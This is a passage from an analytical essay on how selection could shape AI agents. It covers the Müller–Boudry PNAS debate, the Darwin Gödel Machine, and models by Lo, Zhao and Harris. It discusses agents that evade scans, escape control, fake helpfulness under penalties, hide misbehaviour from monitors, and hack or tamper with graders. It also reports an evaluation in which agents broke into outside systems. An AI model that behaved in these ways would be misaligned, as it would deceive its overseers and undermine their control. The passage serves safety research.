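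In Müller and colleagues' "breeder" scenario, people set the selection criteria and control reproduction. One of the paper's examples, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, is AutoML-Zero, which evolved short programs from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered core ideas in machine learning. In the "ecosystem" scenario, nobody sets the criteria, and whatever persists and spreads becomes common. The parasites in Tierra evolved under such conditions. Müller and colleagues consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe.

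They also think the ability to evolve towards greater complexity may be a more important threshold than human-level intelligence. The rabies virus has no intelligence, yet it changes the behaviour of mammals in ways that help it spread. Cyanobacteria made much of the planet hostile to earlier organisms by releasing oxygen as a waste product. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research press release *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an efficient self-replicating AI would sooner or later divert resources that people need to survive.

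AI might also evolve faster than organisms do. Bacteria can acquire resistance genes from other lineages, but they can't search for the genes they need. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* describes the paper's suggestion that a language model could predict which functions it needs in order to replicate, then find and incorporate code that provides them.

The PNAS paper answers Boudry and Friederich directly, and Boudry responded on his blog. Their dispute covers three main points.

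Müller and colleagues object that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model. The company may have selected for docility, but platforms may then select for engagement, and criminals may select for skill at attacking computers.

Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Farmers and dog owners produced today's crops and dogs without any central plan, and their different preferences led to many breeds. Having many different people select AIs should likewise make it less likely that all AIs become selfish. If some AIs become addictive, as cigarettes did, it will be because somebody wanted to profit.

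Boudry is probably right about convergence, but this doesn't rule out a harmful minority. Even if a thousand breeders are careful, one careless breeder can do harm if their agents can spread. A breeder of vicious dogs has to house and feed every puppy, whereas one person can release an agent that pays for its own copies. A human's intent to profit matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't lessen the harm to a chatbot's victim or limit how far a trait can spread.

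**Intelligence and control.** Farmers select cows for milk and maize for larger ears. Neither trait helps the organism escape, so thousands of years of breeding haven't weakened the farmer's control. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, and Müller and colleagues describe this selection as "closing the very gap that enables human control".

Boudry answers with the example of chess computers. Programmers have selected them for playing strength for decades, and they now play far better than any grandmaster but have not become harder to control. Boudry argues that a desire to dominate has to come from deliberate programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

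The chess example shows that ability needn't bring a motive to escape. But playing chess well doesn't help a program escape, whereas writing code and finding security flaws might. Selecting agents for those skills makes any escape attempt more likely to succeed, whether it results from a badly specified task, a criminal's instructions or a goal the agent acquired in training. Müller and colleagues are right that human control becomes harder to maintain, but they haven't shown that selection for ability also produces a motive to escape.

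Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and colleagues argue that any attempt to control evolving AI that is less than 100% effective will likewise favour agents that can evade it.

Suppose a million unsupervised agents are running, and 100 of them have a variation that hides them from security scans. Both groups double in number every week. The scan then removes 90% of the detectable agents and none of the hidden ones.

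| Week | Detectable agents | Hidden agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 39,996 | 400 | 40,396 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| 6 | 64 | 6,400 | 6,464 |
| 14 | 0 | 1,638,400 | 1,638,400 |

After four weeks, the campaign has eliminated 99.7% of the agents. Ten weeks later there are more agents than at the start, and the scan can't detect any of them.

If there had been no hidden agents at the start, the same imperfect scan would probably have eliminated the whole population in about nine weeks, unless a hidden variant arose in the meantime. Imperfect control always favours evasion, but it can still succeed, as it did when people eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone. Doctors combine drugs because a pathogen is less likely to resist all of them, and a second, independent scan would help in the same way. If it also missed only one agent in 10,000,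 about one in 100 million would escape both, and a population of a million would probably contain none.

Boudry accepts the analogy with antibiotics and thinks that some AIs will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through malice. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which well-behaved AIs help hunt the feral ones. He also argues that because parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction, feral AIs could win permanently only if one of them improved too fast for anyone to respond. But parasites can do terrible damage without exterminating their hosts. In the virulence model, the most successful strain may kill half of the hosts it infects.

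A reader of Boudry's blog pointed out that AIs could be feral but never wild. Feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people bred. Escaped agents might likewise stay docile for a while. But Boudry's thousands of generations may pass quickly. At one generation a day, a thousand take less than three years, and an agent that rewrites its own code can change a lot in one generation.

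### A test case: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Müller and colleagues say some current techniques are "edging closer" to an ecosystem scenario, and they give the Darwin Gödel Machine as an example. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. The name refers to computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed Gödel machine, which changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

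They began with one agent that could run commands and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system:

1. picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring;
2. has the parent study records of its own test results and propose a new feature;
3. has the parent write the feature into a copy of its code;
4. tests the new agent on programming problems and adds it to the archive, provided that it runs and can still edit code.

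The code around the language model varies, including the agent's tools and its way of working, but the model's weights never change. A new agent inherits its parent's code with the latest change. Agents are scored on two sets of programming problems, SWE-bench, which consists mostly of repairs to existing software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot. Versions without self-improvement, or without the archive, did worse.

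Boudry rightly classes this as breeding, because people chose the tests that largely determine which agents reproduce. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, which the agents couldn't edit. The agents ran in a sandbox, a closed computing environment, under human oversight. An agent could gain from seizing computing power or hiding from its makers only if doing so raised its score. Even a low-scoring agent kept its place in the archive and some chance of reproducing, so selection was much gentler than a struggle for survival.

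The system still gives some support to Müller and colleagues. Agents propose and carry out the changes, so people no longer direct the variation. Zhang and colleagues also chose coding tests because an agent that codes better should be better at modifying itself, so they were deliberately selecting for the ability to produce improved offspring. This is safe while only people control which agents reproduce, but it makes securing that control more important.

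Some related systems give agents more control over the process. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, in which agents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses the performance of all of an agent's descendants to guide evolution. Letting agents decide how to score themselves or which of them reproduce would be the most important change, because people would then no longer be the breeders.

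### The exchange of July 2026

PNAS published a condensed version of Boudry's objections alongside *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), by his opponents Müller, Steels and Szathmáry. They begin with the precautionary principle from the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could cause society to collapse, they want policy to address the worst outcomes within the range of expert opinion.

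Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that precaution can do harm. Several countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, for example, although COVID-19 caused far more clots than the vaccine did. This is a reasonable objection to halting AI development in general, but a much weaker one to a narrow ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would give up few benefits. Boudry supports such a ban.

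Müller and colleagues also argue that breeding can go wrong because developers will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, without understanding what happens inside. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, a developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 1% chance of seeing the failure. If customers then give the agent's copies ten million tasks a day, the failure will happen about ten times a day. Boudry replies that breeders always judged animals by their behaviour and appearance, and accepts that this carries some risk. But a developer can put a flaw into millions of copies overnight, while a breeder's mistake affects only one litter at first.

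Müller and colleagues say that deception gives an AI leverage over people, whether it comes from evolution or from training. The AI could use this to gain new capabilities, including the ability to replicate with inherited variation. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, as they can appear to be in love. A moth with false eyes on its wings has no intentions either, but its genes spread if the trick works. Boudry sees no such feedback for a deployed language model.

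That last claim is hard to reconcile with Boudry's own observation that laboratories retrain models that appear deceptive. If getting caught makes a model less likely to survive in its present form, then retraining favors models that deceive people without getting caught. Neither side measures whether this feedback is strong enough to matter.

Müller and colleagues argue that the threat is close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve, but say it could allow a transition to uncontrolled evolution. For that to happen, the copies would also have to find resources, vary and persist.

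Müller and colleagues also drew a comparison with COVID-19, asking in the original paper whether AI was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the virus came from a lineage that had evolved in the wild for a very long time, whereas AI has always been domesticated. Müller and colleagues replied that their point was that people knew the routes by which new animal diseases arise and could have regulated them more strictly. Boudry doubts that anyone had mapped every route, and expects feral AIs to be just as hard to predict. If he is right, it makes more sense to restrict unsupervised copying in general than to wait for a particular dangerous agent to appear.

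### Engineering, or a merger?

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, objects to describing engineering as evolution. Bryson has long argued that people build and own AI systems and remain responsible for what those systems do. Saying that a product "evolved" can make a company's decision look like an act of nature. This is a good reason to name whoever chose the selection criteria, as with the sales agents that exaggerate. But selection can still explain, without excusing anyone, how the company got a result that nobody there had planned.

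In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that people and AI could become so dependent on each other that selection acts on them as a unit. Similar transitions happened when ancient microbes merged to form the complex cells that make up animals and plants, and when single cells joined to form bodies.

*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, an earlier paper by Rainey, stresses that such a transition requires a new, clearly defined unit of selection. People and their AI would have to be inherited together, for instance if parents passed the contents of their AI devices to their children. Dependence alone isn't enough. At present, people replace their assistants many times in a human generation, and companies copy agents without copying their users. Selection can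 therefore change the agents much faster than it could change any partnership between a family and its AI. A merger might protect people, since an agent that depended on its family's survival would gain little by ruining it. But in many earlier transitions, the merging parties lost their autonomy.

### What it would take to control copying

Müller and colleagues want to keep AI in the breeder scenario. According to The Brighter Side of News, they propose that agents need human approval before they deploy or host themselves. They would treat adapters (small files that modify a model) and merged models as genetic material, recording their origin and reviewing them before use. They would use routine testing to make deception a disadvantage. They also call for licences, staged releases, audits and ways for people to override a system. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research goes further in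 its press release, saying that central human control over reproduction must be "absolute and complete".

Complete control would be extremely hard. Nobody can recall model weights that thousands of people have already downloaded, and people with their own hardware don't need a cloud company's permission to run them. As with permits in the Malthusian example, scarcity would also make each unlicensed copy more profitable. Partial controls can still help if they remove agents faster than the agents multiply and if the controls don't all share the same weakness.

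Regulators would also need to know which systems the rules cover. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter that PNAS published on 10 July, suggest checking for five properties:

- The system can replicate or start new instances on its own.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- It can vary, for example by rewriting or retraining itself.
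- Something selects among the variants, such as a benchmark, the market or success at evading controls.
- It has access to the outside world through browsers, cloud services, robots or the like.

The Darwin Gödel Machine has inherited code, variation and selection, but people run the selection inside a sandbox. Regulators who checked only for an evolutionary loop would therefore treat a supervised experiment much like an escaped lineage. To tell the two apart, they would also have to ask who can stop the copying, and whether an agent can still reproduce after that person forbids it.

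Rana and Singh would require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering prompts, memories, tools and model merges. Agents wouldn't be allowed to acquire cloud computing by themselves or deploy themselves without supervision. Each variant would carry a digital signature that its developer could revoke, and independent logs would record risky actions. Developers would also test in advance whether agents still accept shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

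Signatures work only if computers block agents that lack a valid one, so cloud companies would have to check them and governments would have to require it. Lineage records would be useful even where enforcement is weak. Investigators who found a deceptive agent could trace its relatives and see whether the deceptive ones had left more copies than the honest ones, a measurement that both sides of the July exchange lacked.

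## Mathematical models of selection among AI systems

Records of which agents leave more copies would show which traits selection favors. Without them, a mathematical model can still show how large an advantage a trait needs in order to spread, and what would cancel that advantage. Lo and Zhao model when agents that help people would outgrow agents that don't. Harris models what happens when AIs design their own successors while people decide how much computing power each one gets. Neither model implies that selfish agents always win. In both, the outcome depends heavily on how well people can tell which agents are actually useful to them.

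### Helping people as insurance

Samuel Butler's 1863 letter suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on people. Lo and Zhao examine this idea in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*. In their model, each copy of an agent either helps people, for example by maintaining infrastructure they rely on, or is "self-directed". Helping costs a copy a fraction $c$ of its income, while a self-directed copy spends all its income on making more copies. Each lineage inherits a share of helpful behaviour, so in a lineage with a share of 0.3, 30% of the copies help in any generation. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting about three months to a year.

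In an ordinary generation, helping people only slows a lineage down. But the copies in a lineage share weights, hardware and suppliers, so in each generation there is a probability $p$ that they all fail together. After such a failure, a copy leaves successors only if people restore it or it can restore itself. People try to restore the copies that helped them, with accuracy $s$, so they restore a helpful copy with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$.

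Suppose a shared failure strikes one generation in twenty, helping costs 10% of income, people judge correctly 95% of the time, and agents can't restore themselves. In an ordinary generation, a self-directed copy leaves 1.5 copies and a helpful one leaves 1.35. After a failure, each copy that people restore leaves one. Here is how three lineages grow over nineteen ordinary generations and one failure:

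| Lineage | Growth in an ordinary generation | Growth in a failure | Size after 20 generations (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never helps | × 1.50 | × 0.05 | 111 |
| Always helps | × 1.35 | × 0.95 | 284 |
| Helps 45% of the time | × 1.43 | × 0.46 | 421 |

The average self-directed copy leaves more successors than the average helpful one, 1.43 against 1.33. But growth compounds, so a lineage that loses 95% of its members in one bad generation falls behind lineages that lose less. The mixed lineage does best because it gives up a little growth in good generations to avoid near-extinction in bad ones. This result doesn't require the copies to understand the tradeoff or care about people.

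This mechanism works only if helpful agents get something that others don't. Suppose helpful agents make people richer, and people respond by building more data centres that any agent can use. A self-directed lineage benefits too, without giving up the 10%, so it still grows faster. The same happens if people restore copies at random. Butler's argument is therefore incomplete, because a lineage can depend completely on people and still gain nothing by helping them.

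### How much help selection favours

If people give no rewards in ordinary times, the share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run is

$$f^*=\underbrace{\frac{p}{c}}_{\text{hedge}}-\underbrace{(1-p)\frac{1-s}{r}}_{\text{leakage}}-\underbrace{(1-p)\frac{h_A/h_H}{r}}_{\text{substitution}},\qquad r=2s-1$$

with anything below zero counted as zero and anything above one as one. Here $h_A$ is the number of copies an agent leaves after a failure by restoring itself, and $h_H$ is the number it leaves because people restore it. The quantity $r$ is the difference between a helpful copy's chance of restoration and a self-directed copy's.

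The hedge term is the value of helping as insurance. It rises when failures are more common and falls when helping costs more. The leakage term accounts for self-directed copies that people restore by mistake, which get the insurance without paying for it. The substitution term accounts for agents' ability to restore themselves, which makes human help less valuable. With $p=0.05$, $c=0.10$ and $s=0.95$, as in the example, the terms are:

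| Agents' own restoration capacity, relative to people's | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Favoured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| about 0.42 or more | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 or more | 0 |

Agents can therefore stop helping while their ability to restore themselves is still less than half of people's. When that ability is 0.42, a self-directed copy leaves an average of 0.47 successors after a failure. Helping would add another 0.9, but that is no longer worth 10% of income.

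How accurately people judge matters just as much. If agents can't restore themselves, selection favours some help only when people judge correctly more than 74% of the time. If agents have 0.3 of people's restoration capacity, the requirement rises to 89%, and above 0.53 even perfect judgement isn't enough. If failures struck only one generation in a hundred, selection would favour at most 10% helpful behaviour, however well people judged.

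The formula doesn't include the growth rate in ordinary times, so crowding that slows every lineage equally would leave the favoured share unchanged. The insurance effect could therefore persist in the Malthusian condition.

A bigger weakness is that Lo and Zhao assume each copy chooses independently, so a lineage can mix the two behaviors. Copies of one model may well all make the same choice. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider the extreme case in which all copies in a lineage act alike in each generation. Selection then favors either always helping or never helping. In the example, it favors always helping only while agents have less than about 0.09 of people's restoration capacity. When copies choose independently, help doesn't disappear until agents have 0.42 of that capacity.

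### How agents could stop needing people

Agents might insure themselves by buying backups. In the example, helping costs a copy 10% of its income and brings it an average of 0.9 extra copies after a failure. If spending that 10% on backups would bring more than 0.9, selection favours lineages that buy backups and never help. At that threshold, the best lineage switches from spending about 4.5% of its income on helping people to spending about 4.5% on backups, and its helpful share drops from 45% to zero. A steady record of helpfulness would therefore give little warning of the change. Selection could also produce power-seeking this way, since lineages gain control over their own survival without any agent working out why that is useful.

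Helpful behaviour can disappear even if agents' technology doesn't improve. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of copies, and agents begin with a tenth of people's restoration capacity. Selection then favours a 34% share of helpful behaviour. If the number of agents grows a little more than fourfold, people can do so much less for each agent that this share falls to zero.

If agents can keep growing without people, help eventually disappears for good. Otherwise, failures shrink their population until human restoration matters again, and selection favours help for a while. Agents may need to restore only a tiny fraction of their copies to keep growing on their own. In the example, nineteen ordinary generations multiply a self-directed lineage about 2,200-fold, so it can keep growing if it restores slightly more than one in 2,200 of its copies after each failure.

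People might also stop checking which agents deserve restoration, because checking takes effort while the benefits of having helpful agents may go to everyone. Lo and Zhao treat this as selection among people. If checkers get no extra benefit, they leave fewer descendants than non-checkers, and checking dies out. If checkers get some private benefit, checking can sustain itself, but only once enough people do it. In the example, if checkers are 95% accurate and everyone else restores agents at random, agents have no incentive to help until more than 54% of people check.

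Human reproduction is unlikely to drive this process, since one human generation lasts as long as 25 to 120 AI generations. But companies could produce a similar result much faster. A cloud provider that investigated each agent before restarting it would have higher costs than one that restarted every agent without investigating, but customers of both would benefit from better-behaved agents.

### Enough help for people to survive

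Selection might favour some help but less than people need. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity makes the human population grow faster and self-directed activity makes it grow more slowly, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If AI's influence can grow without limit, people need a helpful share above

$$f_{\text{req}}=\frac{\beta_-}{\beta_++\beta_-}$$

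where $\beta_+$ is the benefit of a unit of helpful activity and $\beta_-$ is the harm of a unit of self-directed activity. If helpful activity does twice as much good as self-directed activity does harm, people need a share above one third. The 45% in the worked example would be enough, but the 13% would not. In the second case, agents continue to help people to some extent while the human population falls towards zero. To stay above one third, agents' restoration capacity would have to remain below 0.11 of people's.

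That prediction depends heavily on the assumption that self-directed agents harm people, which Lo and Zhao don't derive from an account of what such agents do. If the agents ignored people, $\beta_-$ would be zero and people would survive without any help. The model is more worrying if agents that use all their resources to copy themselves also take energy, land or computing power that people need.

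In the model, AI can't drive people to extinction if agents can't restore themselves at all and people's ability to restore them shrinks with the human population. As people decline, each failure destroys more of the AI population, which gives people a chance to recover. If agents can restore themselves well enough to grow without people, human decline can instead reinforce itself, because a smaller human population can restore less and agents then have less reason to help. Chance can then decide the outcome. In 1,000 simulations with the same starting point, agents became helpful enough for lasting human growth within ten human generations in 52%. An early run of failures tended to favour people, because it held back the AI population while the human population grew.

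Lo and Zhao also drew 400,000 random combinations of values for the probability of failure, the cost of helping, people's accuracy and the share of help that people need. Selection favoured enough help in only 2.4% of them, even though agents could not restore themselves. With more favourable ranges for all four quantities, the figure was 99.7%. The result therefore depends mostly on quantities that nobody has measured, so neither figure is a forecast.

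### When penalties favour faking

People could also punish agents that don't help, for instance by denying them computing power. Lo and Zhao model this as a penalty that removes some fraction of the copies an agent would otherwise leave. They leave out shared failures and compare four types of agent:

- Self-directed agents make no effort to help, but evaluators fail to notice one in ten of them.
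- Compliant agents spend 10% of their income on helping, but evaluators wrongly penalise one in ten.
- Display agents don't help, and spend 15% of their income on looking as if they do.
- Escape agents spend 20% of their income on copying themselves where people can't penalise them.

The table gives the number of copies each type leaves, relative to a self-directed agent that faces no penalty:

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape | Most successful |
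|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Display |

Real compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. A weaker penalty hurts an agent less than helping does, while under a stronger one, compliant agents lose so much when evaluators misjudge them that faking becomes the safer choice.

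Better evaluation would solve this problem more reliably than a carefully chosen penalty. If evaluators made half as many mistakes, compliant agents would beat display agents even under a 100% penalty. But if looking helpful took less than 10% of an agent's income, faking would use less of it than helping, and no penalty would favour real compliance. Some evidence suggests that pressure can produce faking. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment in which developers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour that showed in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour but continued it.

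Compliance can also fade once the penalties end. Suppose helping costs 5% of income, people restore agents at random, and fifty AI generations pass in one human generation. Over that human generation, fully helpful agents decline by about 92% relative to self-directed ones. If people continue to favour helpful agents, the decline is slower, which can make it harder to notice. In simulations where people judged more accurately, agents were helpful at least 87% of the time, on average, over the first human generation after controls ended. Selection was reducing that share towards levels between 20% and 48%, but it took 12 to 45 human generations to get close.

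People may lose the ability to penalize AI agents. Lo and Zhao assume that enforcement requires people who can manage without AI, and that selection among people preserves this independence only because it protects them when AI fails. If independence lowers fitness by 30% and AI fails in 3% of human generations, only 10% of people remain independent. If a fully independent population could impose a 50% penalty, this population could impose only 5%, which is too little to make agents help when helping lowers their own fitness by 10%. Reliable AI could therefore weaken human control more than unreliable AI would.

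### AIs that design their successors

Lo and Zhao's lineages pass on the same behaviour generation after generation. In Harris's model, by contrast, each AI designs its successors and may change almost everything about them. The possible designs form an endlessly branching tree in which no design appears twice. People can't control which successors an AI proposes, but they decide how much computing power each one gets, and that amount is its fitness.

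An AI with high fitness can still be outnumbered in the long run if its descendants have low fitness. Suppose design A has a fitness of 3 and all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while design B has a fitness of 1 and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. If the two start in equal numbers, A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation. B's lineage overtakes A's in the third generation, and after ten generations it is 512 times its original size, while A's is still 3 times.

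Harris measures this long-run success with the lineage exponent:

$$g_n=\lim_{T\to\infty}\Big(\langle f(0)\rangle_n\,\langle f(1)\rangle_n\cdots\langle f(T-1)\rangle_n\Big)^{1/T}$$

Here $\langle f(t)\rangle_n$ is the average fitness of design $n$'s descendants after $t$ generations. The lineage exponent is the constant growth factor per generation that would produce the same long-run growth. It is 1 for A and 2 for B. If one group of designs has a higher exponent than all the others, that group's share of the population tends to 100%. When growth fluctuates so much that the limit doesn't exist, Harris uses an upper and a lower version of the exponent.

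A descendant's exponent cannot exceed its ancestor's, because everything the descendant produces also belongs to the ancestor's lineage. Many branches have lower exponents, and their share of the population shrinks towards zero even if they do well at first. A company that gives computing power to whichever AI performs best today could therefore be backing a branch that will soon fall behind.

Average fitness needn't rise. If each AI designs exactly one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, fitness may fall to zero. People can give the successors less computing power, but they have no better design to switch to. Fisher's theorem rules out such a decline only when copying is perfect. More realistically, an AI might produce several bad generations on the way to a much better one.

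Harris shows that fitness approaches its highest reachable level if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which then makes only exact copies. Suppose an AI with a fitness of 2 makes a locked copy one time in ten, and all its other successors have a fitness of 1. The locked copies are outnumbered nine to one at first, but they double each generation while the number of others stays the same. After four more generations, the locked copies are 64% of the population.

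Locked copies, which are clones that never redesign themselves, preserve each success, and new designs can replace them only by doing better. Under Harris's conditions, locked copies come to make up nearly the whole population, while a shrinking minority of AIs continues to look for improvements.

If each AI has a fixed chance of producing a successor at least as good as itself, that sets a lower bound on long-run average growth, but fitness can still rise and fall forever. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking may not prevent failures from being common, because a new design could be so successful that its descendants outnumber all the older locked copies, even if most of those descendants are useless.

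An AI with high fitness is also not necessarily useful to people. If usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and is bounded above and below, the population's average usefulness approaches the average for designs at the highest fitness. But if a single bad AI can cause a catastrophe, it matters little that nearly all the others are excellent.

### When deception adds to fitness

To study deception, Harris models an AI's fitness as the sum of two parts, one from its real capability and one from misleading the people who evaluate it. An AI can have any combination of the two, and they evolve independently. If fitness has a limit and locked copies are possible, selection pushes both parts to their highest reachable values.

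Suppose capability can add up to 10 to an AI's fitness and deception up to 1. The population's average fitness approaches 11, which is possible only if nearly every AI is close to maximally capable and maximally deceptive. Deception spreads even though capability can add ten times as much fitness, because an AI can have both. If every AI were maximally capable, but 1% were also maximally deceptive and the rest not deceptive at all, the deceptive AIs would make up more than half the population after 49 generations.

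Harris's result depends on the assumption that capability and deception are independent. If keeping up a deception took enough effort to lower an AI's capability score by more than 1, honest AIs would have the higher total. Similarly, if evaluators caught and punished deception often enough that it lowered fitness, the population in the same model would move towards honesty. The result is best read as a warning about any evaluation in which deception increases fitness on balance, rather than a prediction that it always will.

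Locking also prevents the kind of correction that kept deception down in the earlier retraining example. In Harris's model, a locked deceptive copy has only deceptive descendants. A developer who can still retrain every copy therefore has a defence that the model omits, although retraining would have to work on the AIs that are best at appearing honest.

### Scoring agents objectively

Harris suggests allocating computing power by purely objective criteria, such as an AI's performance on a well-defined computational task. If no human judgement affects reproduction, an AI gains nothing by fooling a human judge. For example, a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so a persuasive explanation won't change the result.

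The weakness, as Harris acknowledges, is reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose of the test. Harris expects objective scoring to remove the selection pressure for deceiving human evaluators, but AIs could still learn to exploit the scoring program. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents each had to capture a "flag" from a target program, a highly objective criterion. An independent investigation found that much of the agents' activity went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them also helped break into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident shows that removing people from the scoring doesn't make it secure, though it doesn't show that selection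 produced the agents' behaviour.

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao calculate how much agents gain by testing more variants of themselves. On the easiest problems, trying ten variants per generation instead of one nearly triples what search adds to the speed of adaptation. If the tests reward the wrong behaviour, the extra search leads agents to it sooner, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, but perhaps slowly. An objective score therefore needs independent checks on whether it still measures what people want, and faster self-improvement makes those checks more urgent.

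Scores also tend to measure whether the task was done and leave out the rules for doing it. Brennan and colleagues imagine a lineage whose members must choose in each generation between finishing a task and following a rule. The environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%. All copies in a generation face the same environment, and those that choose wrongly leave no successors. A lineage that always finishes the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule, which takes five generations on average. The lineage that grows fastest has 80% of its copies finish the task and 20% follow the rule. But in a test that rewards only finished tasks, copies that follow the rule earn no reward, so selection favours agents that always put the task first.

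This mixture, like Lo and Zhao's insurance, depends on shared risk. If each customer judged a separate copy, the lineage would grow fastest by always finishing the task, because it would lose only the 20% of copies whose customers cared more about the rule. A regulator that suspended every copy of a model after a serious violation would therefore put more pressure on the lineage than one that removed only the copy responsible.

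Brennan and colleagues show that if developers give an agent fixed weights for its task and a rule, the agent will break the rule when the task is valuable enough, however small the task's weight. For example, an assistant might refuse to share a confidential document until somebody made the request sound urgent enough. Brennan and colleagues compare this agent with one that learns from experience how often people reward breaking each rule. If the second agent starts with one imaginary case in which sharing the document was rewarded and one in which it wasn't, and then meets 98 real cases in which it wasn't, its chance of sharing is 1 in 100, however urgent the request.

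That training can wear off. If developers then put the agent in a test that always rewards sharing, its chance of sharing reaches 10% after ten cases and 50% after 98. Longer experience with people takes proportionally longer to undo, but dangerous violations can become common well before the agent's usual behaviour changes. An agent that forgets old cases is even more vulnerable. When a single violation could be disastrous, Brennan and colleagues see a case for a built-in prohibition, though a mistaken prohibition can also do harm because experience can't correct it.

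### Paying agents that help

Lo and Zhao offer a different remedy, which is to reward helpful agents in ordinary times as well as restoring them after failures. Let $B$ be the reward as a fraction of an agent's ordinary income. People give it to helpful and self-directed agents with the same accuracy $s$ as before. Selection favours agents that always help if

$$(2s-1)\,B\ge c$$

which resembles Hamilton's rule, with people's accuracy in place of relatedness. In the worked example, a reward of about 11% of income is enough. If people judged correctly only 75% of the time, it would have to be 20%.

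Rewards of this size are much more robust than insurance. They work even if shared failures are rare, and even if agents can restore themselves, because a helpful agent does at least as well as a self-directed one in every generation. In the 400,000 random combinations, even a smaller reward of 20% raised the proportion with enough help from 2.4% to 36.4%.

This remedy works only if people keep paying. At 95% accuracy, they would pay helpful agents about a tenth of those agents' income in every generation. People can afford this while they own most of the economy, as they do in Hanson's growth model, but it would be much harder if agents came to hold most of the resources. People must also judge which agents really help, which is the kind of judgement Harris would like to remove. Objective scoring is probably better where a computer can check the result, such as a proof or a delivery time.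 Where it can't, people have to judge, and they get more from each payment by judging more accurately.

### What the models leave out

The two models make nearly opposite assumptions about who controls copying and how much agents can change:

| | Lo and Zhao | Harris |
|---|---|---|
| How AIs change | Lineages keep a fixed share of helpful behaviour | Each AI can design very different successors |
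| Who controls copying | People influence it through restoration, rewards and penalties, but agents may outgrow them | People allocate all computing power |
| Shared failures | Central to the main result | None |
| Human population | Grows or shrinks in response to AI | Not included |
| How AIs affect one another | Mainly by competing for scarce human restoration | Only by competing for shares of the population |

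Harris assumes that people always control computing power. This makes the result about deception more troubling, because that result doesn't require any AI to escape, but it also means the model can't describe uncontrolled selection. Harris also leaves out communication, alliances and the exchange of code between lineages. People and AIs in the model don't adapt their strategies to each other, so evaluators don't become more careful however often they are fooled.

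In Lo and Zhao's main results, agents usually adopt the most successful behaviour immediately, although in their simulations this can take hundreds of generations. Their agents don't plan ahead or try to influence the institutions that judge them. A capable agent might help people until it had good enough backups and then stop, without waiting for selection to replace it.

Neither model specifies how exploitation produces gains. Self-directed agents in Lo and Zhao's model harm people but gain nothing from the harm; their only advantage is that they don't give anything up to help. Harris assumes that deception benefits the agent. Neither model includes an agent that reproduces by using another agent's resources, so neither can show whether parasites would spread through a population of AIs or how their hosts would respond.

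## Parasites in artificial-life experiments

In some artificial-life experiments, programs reproduce by using other programs' resources. Researchers in this field put simple programs into a computer's memory and leave them to copy themselves, mutate and compete. Nobody picks the winners, so the selection is uncontrolled, though the programs are far simpler than AI agents.

### Tierra

The best-known system is Tierra, a simulated computer that the biologist Thomas Ray built to see what evolution would produce from a single program. Ray calls that program the ancestor in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). The ancestor was 80 instructions long and could only copy itself. It measured its own length, reserved that much memory for a daughter program, and ran a copying routine that transferred its instructions one at a time.

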